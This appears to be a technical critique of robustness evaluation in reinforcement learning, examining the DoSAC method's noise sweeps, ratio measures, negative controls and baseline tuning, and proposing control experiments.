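Averaging policies that fail abruptly at different strengths can produce a gradual slope that no single policy has. Suppose five policies each return 1000 until they fail and 0 afterwards. One fails before strength 1, another between 1 and 2, and a third between 2 and 3. Their averages at the four strengths are 1000, 800, 600 and 400, the same as method A's curve. An engineer who deploys one of these policies will get either 1000 or 0. Plotting each run as a thin line behind the average shows whether individual policies decline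 gradually or fail abruptly.

A curve may also peak near the training strength. For example, a robot trained in a steady side wind of strength 1 may learn to lean into it. If its return in wind w is 1000 − 200(w − 1)², it earns 800 with no wind, 1000 at strength 1, 800 at strength 2 and 200 at strength 3. Its return at strength 2 is 100% of its clean return, although it is 200 below the peak. A sweep that began at strength 1 would show only the decline.

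DoSAC's noise averages zero, so it gives a robot no steady push to rely on. This is consistent with DoSAC's policies doing far better without the noise. Peaks are more likely in tests like those of Chen and colleagues, where gravity can go up or down. Their most severe level for the walking robots combines results at 0.6 and 1.4 times normal gravity, so it averages over both sides of any peak.

### Ratios near zero

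The share of return kept under noise makes sense only if zero return means no performance, which isn't true on Ant. After noisy training, RPO's return falls from −164.8 in the clean test to −268.0 under noise, a loss of 103 points, yet the share kept is 163%. PPO's return falls from −1.4 to −2.7, and its share is 193%. By this measure, RPO and PPO are the two most robust methods on Ant, far ahead of DoSAC at 2%.

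Subtracting a random policy's return gives the ratio a better zero:

share kept = [R(s) − R_random(s)] / [R(0) − R_random(0)]

In one of the tasks that Chen and colleagues use, a robot arm has to reach a target, and the score is minus the distance to it. A perfect score is 0, and a random policy scores −8.42. If a policy's score falls from −1 to −2, the new raw score is 200% of the old one. Measured from the random policy's score, it falls from 7.42 to 6.42, so the policy keeps 87%.

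The correction depends on the random policy's returns, which Vo and colleagues did not publish. If a random policy scored −50 on clean Ant and −200 on noisy Ant, DoSAC would keep 245.4/2302.3 = 11% of its clean-test lead over that policy, and SAC would keep 15%. If the random policy instead scored 0 under noise, perhaps because it fell over at once, the figures would be 2.0% and 2.4%. A sweep therefore needs the random policy's return at every noise strength.

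Subtracting the random policy's return doesn't make RPO's ratio usable. With the first pair of baselines, RPO scores below the random policy in both tests, so the result of 59% comes from dividing one negative number by another and is meaningless. When a method's clean return isn't clearly above the random policy's, it is better to report returns and points lost and leave out the ratio.

### Eight strengths are not eight experiments

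Testing the same five policies at eight strengths gives forty scores but, as with extra episodes, still only five training runs. Suppose a policy's score at one strength has a correlation of 0.9 with its score at any other, and the spread is the same throughout. Averaging over the eight strengths then multiplies the standard error by

√[(1 + 7 × 0.9)/8] = 0.96

while treating the forty scores as independent would multiply it by 1/√8 = 0.35. The resulting error bar would be 2.7 times too short.

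For the same reason, winning at every strength is weaker evidence than it looks. If two methods were equally good and the eight comparisons were independent, a given method would win all eight only 0.4% of the time. If the comparisons had a correlation of 0.9, it would win all eight about 32% of the time. When policies are retrained at each strength, every point comes from new runs, so the wins are closer to separate confirmations.

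The simplest remedy for a test-time sweep is to reduce each run's curve to one number, such as its average or slope, and compare the five numbers for one method with the five for the other. For strengths 0 to 3, a run's least-squares slope is

b = [−1.5R(0) − 0.5R(1) + 0.5R(2) + 1.5R(3)] / 5

which gives −200 for method A's average curve and −50 for method B's. The average of the runs' slopes equals the slope of the average curve, so nothing is lost by working run by run.

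The average of per-run ratios can differ from the ratio of the averages. Suppose one run falls from 1500 to 300 and another stays at 500. Their average return falls from 1000 to 400, which is 40% kept. But the first run kept 20% and the second kept 100%, for an average of 60%. A paper that reports the share of return kept should specify which it calculated. Some runs may never lose half their return within the grid, so they have no measured half-loss strength. Leaving those runs out would make the method look more fragile than it is.

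Crossing points are especially uncertain. In the opening example, A leads by 50 points at strength 3, and the lead shrinks by 150 points per unit of strength. If the lead at strength 3 has a standard error of 60 points, an error of that size moves the crossing by 60/150 = 0.4, enough to bring it inside the tested range.

Claims about the whole curve require a simultaneous band, which contains the entire true curve in 95% of repeated experiments. Most shaded bands, including those that Agarwal and colleagues drew around their score curves, are pointwise, meaning that they have 95% coverage at each point separately. If errors at eight strengths were independent, a pointwise band would contain all eight true values only 0.95⁸ = 66% of the time. Correlation raises that figure, but usually not to 95%. The Bonferroni correction gives a safe simultaneous band, but with five runs and eight strengths,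 it extends about 5.3 standard errors either side of the average, compared with 2.8 for a pointwise band. That is so wide that one summary per run is usually better.

Chen and colleagues handled the dependence between conditions well in their bootstrap. They resampled whole training runs and used the same draw for every condition of a task, which kept each run's results together. Resampling each condition separately would have treated a bad run's results as independent across conditions.

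### Rereading DoSAC's sweep

Vo and colleagues plot seven methods on four tasks, with eight noise strengths on each of the three robot tasks and seven on LunarLander, giving 31 combinations of task and noise strength. Comparing DoSAC with the other six methods at each one takes 186 comparisons. If all the methods performed equally well, about nine of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Summarizing each run as a single number across noise strengths would reduce the total to 24 comparisons.

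They write that DoSAC "exhibits significantly less sensitivity to rising confounder levels" and that SAC and ACE lose more. They give no measure of sensitivity and no table of values for the sweep, but their main tables report returns for noisy-trained policies at σ = 0 and σ = 1, so we can calculate how much each method loses over that part of the range. The table below shows the points lost and, in brackets, the share of clean return that each method keeps.

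| Robot | DoSAC | SAC | ACE | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2207 (2.0%) | 1514 (2.5%) | 1386 (1.0%) | 929 (−21%) |
| Humanoid | 1837 (22%) | 658 (39%) | 787 (35%) | 455 (47%) |
| Walker2d | 3163 (21%) | 621 (5%) | 2759 (23%) | 2051 (16%) |

DoSAC loses the most points on all three robots, and on none of them does it keep the largest share.

DoSAC's larger loss on Ant is unlikely to be due to chance. Each method's five policies were the same in both tests, so the errors in its two averages may be correlated, but the standard error of its loss can't be more than the sum of the two standard errors, which is 109.5 for DoSAC and 169.4 for SAC. Even with these maximums, the 95% interval for the difference between their losses runs from about 210 to 1170 points. The tables therefore show the reverse of "significantly less sensitivity" for points lost on Ant between σ = 0 and σ = 1.

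The plotted sweep runs from 0.3 to 2.4, so DoSAC's curves could still look flatter, but only if much of its loss came before 0.3, which would make it very sensitive to weak noise. If it was a retraining sweep, losses are measured from the clean-trained returns instead. DoSAC then loses fewer points than ACE on Ant (3456 against 4142), but more than ACE on the other two robots and more than SAC on all three.

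The case for DoSAC is that it has the highest average return on every robot at both σ = 0 and σ = 1, although its leads over SAC on noisy Ant and over ACE on Walker2d could easily be due to chance. On noisy Humanoid, it scores 524.5 to ACE's 430.7, and the 95% interval for that lead is 29 to 158 points, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

A rough version of effective robustness helps to interpret DoSAC's lead on noisy Humanoid. Among DDPG, TD3, SAC and ACE, methods with a higher clean return also have a higher noisy return. A straight line fitted to those four methods predicts a noisy return of 583 at DoSAC's clean return of 2361. The four points flatten towards the top, though, and a line through just TD3 and ACE predicts 521. Four methods are far too few for a reliable baseline, and both predictions extrapolate to nearly twice the highest clean return among them. Still, DoSAC's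 noisy return of 524.5 is about what one would expect given its much higher clean return, so its lead can be explained without any special resistance to noise.

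## Finding out whether the causal correction produced the advantage

DoSAC adds a network, extra policy inputs and another source of randomness to SAC, and any of these could raise its returns whether or not there is a hidden confounder. Vo and colleagues call their comparison of the two algorithms an ablation study, which normally means removing one component to see what it contributes. Going from DoSAC to SAC removes everything new at once, so the comparison can't show which part is responsible.

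### How DoSAC chooses an action

SAC's policy network takes the current state and outputs a probability distribution over actions. DoSAC first runs a module called the Backdoor Reconstructor, which estimates the previous state and action from the current state. DoSAC's policy network then receives both the current state and this estimate.

The guess is there for back-door adjustment, a standard way to remove the influence of a common cause. Let z stand for the previous state and action, and suppose that z blocks every back-door path between the present state and action. The policy DoSAC aims for and the ordinary policy are then

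π(a | do(s)) = Σ_z π(a | s, z) · p(z)

π(a | s) = Σ_z π(a | s, z) · p(z | s)

The adjusted policy weights each possible past by how common it is overall, while the ordinary policy weights it by how common it is among visits to s. Suppose the probability of pushing left is 0.9 after one type of past and 0.1 after any other. If the first type makes up half of all pasts but precedes 80% of visits to s, the ordinary policy pushes left at s with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the adjusted policy does so with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

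A module that accurately infers the past from s would pick that type 80% of the time and so reproduce the ordinary 0.74. The formula needs pasts that are independent of s, but the module infers them from s. The inferred past also gives the policy no information about the environment beyond what s contains, because the module computes it from s and random numbers.

Lemma 2 in the DoSAC paper covers the case without hidden confounders. There are then no back-door paths, so π(a | do(s)) equals π(a | s). Both algorithms train their policy to maximise the average of

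Q(s, a) − α log π

where Q is the estimated return from taking action a in state s, and the other term is a bonus for acting unpredictably. With the two policies equal, DoSAC's objective becomes SAC's. The proof ends by stating that DoSAC reduces to SAC "both in its objective and its behavior".

### Comparing the methods where there is nothing to correct

The lemma allows a negative control, a condition in which the supposed cause is absent, so its effect should be absent too. Vo and colleagues report one in their appendix table of policies trained and tested without noise. If DoSAC's advantage comes from removing confounding, that advantage should disappear there. The intervals below use Welch's method, and the last column gives DoSAC's lead in the same clean test after noisy training.

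| Task | DoSAC, clean training | SAC, clean training | Lead and 95% interval | Lead after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3501.7 ± 54.8 | 496.0 ± 21.3 | 3006 (2856 to 3155) | 699 |
| Humanoid | 3629.7 ± 345.5 | 2284.9 ± 253.6 | 1345 (341 to 2349) | 1282 |
| Walker2d | 2271.5 ± 302.8 | 943.6 ± 229.5 | 1328 (440 to 2215) | 3332 |
| LunarLander | 273.7 ± 5.5 | 272.9 ± 3.7 | 0.8 (−15 to 16) | 11 |

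DoSAC is clearly ahead on all three robots. The tie on LunarLander fits the lemma, but most good methods tie on that task. On Ant, DoSAC's lead is more than four times as large after clean training as after noisy training, and on Humanoid it is about the same after both. The lead on Ant and Humanoid therefore doesn't require a confounder.

In Walker2d, the exception, DoSAC's lead is 2004 points larger after noisy training (95% interval about 1070 to 2938). Most of the increase comes from a rise in DoSAC's return, but the return of ACE, which doesn't correct for hidden confounders, rose even more.

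Vo and colleagues interpret the clean results as showing "the effectiveness of interventional policies even in confounder-free scenarios". That is hard to reconcile with their lemma that the interventional and ordinary policies are the same when there are no confounders.

The noisy conditions may also be negative controls. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) argues that an agent learning from its own actions faces no hidden common cause of action and reward, because it has access to everything that influenced its choices. The paper compares an athlete, who knows about their own injury when deciding whether to shoot, with a coach who learns from watching and doesn't know about the injury. A replay buffer doesn't change this, since earlier versions of the same agent filled it using the same observations. The published version, *When Should Reinforcement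 Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), gives a more general condition, which is that the learner must be able to execute the policy that generated the data.

DoSAC learns online, so this argument supports the earlier finding that its independent noise is only a disturbance. The argument concerns actions and outcomes, so it doesn't rule out misleading correlations within the state, like the one between daylight and traffic. But it suggests that causal correction is more likely to help in offline learning.

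### An undertrained SAC

The simplest other explanation for the advantage is that the SAC baseline was poor. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained their own version of SAC ten times on the same three robots.

| Robot | SAC, Vo and colleagues, 2 million steps | DoSAC, 2 million steps | SAC, Fujimoto and colleagues, 300,000 steps | SAC, Fujimoto and colleagues, 1 million steps |
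|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 496 | 3502 | 1478 | 3681 |
| Humanoid | 2285 | 3630 | 1997 | 4909 |
| Walker2d | 944 | 2272 | 1989 | 4314 |

With half the training, their ordinary SAC scored well above DoSAC on Humanoid and Walker2d and about the same on Ant. The two groups may have used different versions of the tasks, which would make small score differences meaningless but is unlikely to explain a sevenfold one.

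Other sources are consistent with this. Most of the DoSAC baselines followed the CleanRL library, whose documentation page *Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)* lists a return of 4418 on Walker2d for its own version and about 4800 for the version by SAC's inventors. In CleanRL's *SAC Agent Playing Ant-v4*, a single policy averaged 5186 on Ant after 1 million steps.

The settings may partly explain this. CleanRL defaults to 256 units per hidden layer and a policy learning rate of 0.0003, whereas Vo and colleagues used 512 units and a rate of 0.001 for every method. Other SAC code uses 0.001 successfully, so the rate alone may not be the cause. The number of hidden layers in the critic, the network that estimates Q, is also unclear, because the DoSAC appendix gives one in the text and two in the table of settings.

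The same table lists a limit of 10,000 episodes alongside the 2 million steps. If training stopped at whichever limit came first, any robot whose episodes averaged fewer than 200 steps would have trained for less than the full 2 million. A humanoid that fell after 60 steps on average would have trained for only 600,000. The rule would apply equally to every method, but methods that learn slowly would get less training because their robots keep falling early.

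### Bigger or better-shaped networks

DoSAC's extra network might let it beat even a well-tuned SAC, whether or not the causal correction helps. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) changed only the form of SAC's networks, in ways unrelated to causation. It added layers that keep the inputs and internal signals on a steady scale, and shortcuts that let information bypass parts of the network. On a set of difficult simulated humanoid and dog tasks, the shortcuts alone raised the average return by 50 points, one kind of scaling layer alone raised it by 150, and the full design raised it by 550.

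Giving SAC as many parameters as DoSAC may not make the comparison fair. When Lee and colleagues widened ordinary SAC networks from 0.1 to 17 million parameters on three humanoid tasks, returns fell. Widening SAC to match DoSAC's size could therefore weaken the baseline and make the causal correction look better, so the two networks should match in architecture as well as size.

Extra inputs can help even if they add no information. Fujimoto and colleagues trained an additional network to predict a compressed version of the next state, then fed its internal features to the policy and the critic. Both benefited, the critic more than the policy. Their full algorithm, TD7, which also includes other changes, scored 8509 on Ant after 1 million steps, compared with 3942 for TD3. DoSAC's module learns about the previous step instead of the next one, but it could also help by giving the policy useful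 features.

### Different exploration

The random guess may also change how DoSAC explores. SAC normally draws its actions from a bell curve around a single preferred action. A policy that first draws a hidden value and then an action can favor several quite different actions, such as stepping left or right around an obstacle.

Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2022), in *Latent State Marginalization as a Low-cost Approach for Improving Exploration*, built such a policy into an algorithm called SMAC. It has nearly the same mathematical form as DoSAC's:

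π(a | s) = ∫ π(a | z) · q(z | s) dz

Here z can be any internal value that helps the policy, and it doesn't need to resemble the past. SMAC was almost never worse than SAC on ordinary control tasks, and it learned more reliably when rewards were rare.

SMAC also did better than a comparable SAC under noise. It scored 872 against SAC's 721 on a task in which a one-legged robot has to stand up, with part of each camera image blacked out. The result may not carry over to DoSAC, where the noise affects the actions rather than the observations, but it shows that a policy of this kind can be more robust without any causal adjustment.

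A fair comparison of exploration also has to measure how random each policy is. SAC's bonus depends on entropy, a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are. Calculating DoSAC's entropy exactly would require averaging over every possible guess, and using only the guess that led to the chosen action would underestimate it. Because many versions of SAC adjust the bonus to keep entropy near a target, this underestimate would make DoSAC act more randomly than SAC with the same target. Zhang and colleagues found that another shortcut overestimated entropy so badly, with values around 10¹⁸, that their policies learned nothing.

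### What Vo and colleagues could reply

Vo and colleagues could say that Lemma 2 is about objectives and doesn't guarantee equal results from training. Despite the word "behavior" in their proof, this answers the charge that their results contradict the lemma well. Two algorithms with the same objective can still learn different policies after 2 million steps because their networks and exploration differ. But Vo and colleagues would be conceding that something other than deconfounding raises DoSAC's returns in clean training, and it could also be raising them in noisy training.

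DoSAC could also have two advantages, a general one and a causal one that appears only under confounding, and the clean results don't rule this out. Whether its lead over SAC grew can depend on whether the lead is measured in points or as a ratio. On Humanoid, the lead is about the same in points after clean and noisy training, but DoSAC's return rises from 1.6 times SAC's after clean training to 2.2 times after noisy training.

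A poor SAC baseline doesn't explain why DoSAC beats other methods, either. On Ant, DoSAC trails ACE after clean training but leads it after noisy training, a swing of 1507 points, or about eight times its standard error. This is the paper's best evidence that DoSAC has some special resistance to noise. But SAC, which has no correction, improved under the same noisy training, so resistance to noisy training on Ant doesn't show that a causal correction produced it.

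### Controls that would separate the explanations

Most of these explanations predict different results, so a few additional baselines could distinguish between them. Each baseline needs its own tuning and should be run on the same clean and noisy tests as DoSAC.

| Baseline | If it matches DoSAC | If DoSAC stays ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with networks of the same size and form | Network design or tuning explains the lead | The lead depends on what DoSAC does with the extra parts |
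| DoSAC's own network, with the module free to output any useful value | Extra features or randomness are enough | Learning to guess the past helps |
| SAC that receives the true previous state and action | Access to the past is enough, and guessing it adds nothing | The lead doesn't come from information about the past |
| SAC trained on many noise strengths | Practice with varied noise is enough for robustness | Varied practice doesn't replace DoSAC's method |

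The baseline with the true previous step is especially useful if the noise is serially correlated. A policy that knows its last position and push can work out the last gust and predict the next one. DoSAC's guess can't supply that knowledge. If the noise is independent, the last gust doesn't help predict the next, so the true past should help only by making training easier.

Another control is to retrain DoSAC with shuffled guesses, so that the policy receives a guess the module made for some other state. If returns don't change, the guess doesn't need to fit the policy's current state, and the benefit probably comes from the extra randomness or the larger network. If returns drop, the policy was using the match between guess and state. That would point to the guesses being useful features rather than to a causal correction, because back-door adjustment calls for pasts drawn without regard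 to the present state, which is roughly what shuffling provides. The shuffling has to take place during training, since a policy that first receives mismatched guesses in a test may fail simply because they are unfamiliar.

The most direct control is a real confounder whose strength can change while the amount of noise stays the same. For DoSAC, the gusts could follow

u_t = ρ u_{t−1} + √(1 − ρ²) ε_t

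where ε_t is fresh noise with the same variance as u. The variance of the gusts is then the same at every ρ. At ρ = 0 they are independent, as in DoSAC's experiments, and as ρ rises, the robot's state becomes more informative about the coming gust. If DoSAC and a matched SAC perform equally at ρ = 0 and DoSAC pulls ahead as ρ rises, that would be good evidence for the correction. A lead that stays the same at every ρ would suggest a general improvement.

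Persistent gusts are harder to cope with than independent gusts of the same size. At ρ = 0.9, their total push over a long stretch varies about 4.4 times as much. The tester should therefore train and test both methods at every ρ. The tester should also include a clean test, because a correction that ignores the link between state and wind could lower returns while that link holds and raise them once it is gone.

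A different design suits offline methods that correct for confounding between action and outcome. Suppose a demonstrator controls a robot that moves by a + u, and chooses

a = b(s) − [r u + √(1 − r²) v]

where b(s) is the planned push, u is the coming gust and v is independent noise with the same distribution as u. If both are normally distributed, the spread of the recorded pushes and the size of the gusts are the same at every r. But in the record, each additional unit of push appears to move the robot by only 1 − r units, when it would really move it by one. DoSAC's adjustment shouldn't remove this bias, because the previous step reveals nothing about a fresh gust. If its lead over a matched SAC nevertheless grew with r, the stated mechanism couldn't be the reason.

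### An audit that found a different cause

*Memory or a Clock?* is a good example of such an audit. Reveron-Fonseca began with the LSTM's 25-point lead over the network without memory. The obvious explanation was that the LSTM remembers where it has seen objects, but the lead could also have come from its size, about four times larger, or its ability to count steps. Counting helps because there is a 32-step limit and the reward for picking up the ball shrinks with time.

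The next experiment trained new networks for 300,000 steps and tested them on the 64 sealed maps. Some of the memory-free networks received the time step as an extra input.

| Network | Parameters | Success without the time step | Success with the time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no memory | about 2,900 | 61.9% | 90.7% |
| Large, no memory | about 11,400 | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | about 11,400 | 67.0% | 91.5% |
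| LSTM | about 11,400 | 95.0% | not tested |

Without the time step, enlarging the memory-free network to the LSTM's size improved it by only 3.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. Adding the time step improved it by 26.6 points. On the ten seeds the main networks shared, the LSTM led the small memory-free network by 34 points. Reveron-Fonseca attributes 9% of that lead to size, 78% to the time step and 13% to whatever else the LSTM does.

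The LSTM used its memory mostly to keep track of time. Erasing that memory lowered its performance by 28 points, but supplying the time step to the same network, with its memory still erased, restored 24 of them. An ordinary ablation, which would have stopped after the erasure, would have wrongly suggested that the drop came from forgetting the scene. Similarly, if DoSAC did worse without its reconstructed past, that would show that the reconstruction module was useful, but not that it removed confounding.

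Reveron-Fonseca also checked whether the LSTM's internal state contained the time. A linear formula predicting the step number from that state explained 84% of the variation in step number, compared with 52% for an untrained LSTM. The trained LSTM's state contained almost no such information when its memory was erased.

To count as a success for memory, the LSTM had to beat the large memory-free network with the time step by at least 15 points, a threshold set before any of these runs began. It won by only 3.3 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 6.0, which would have passed a test of statistical significance alone. Some of the most informative networks were added later, including the large memory-free network without the time step and the erased LSTM with the time step, so the percentage split is exploratory. The study also covers only one task and one learning algorithm, and it doesn't show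 whether the last few points come from remembering the scene or from tracking time more accurately.
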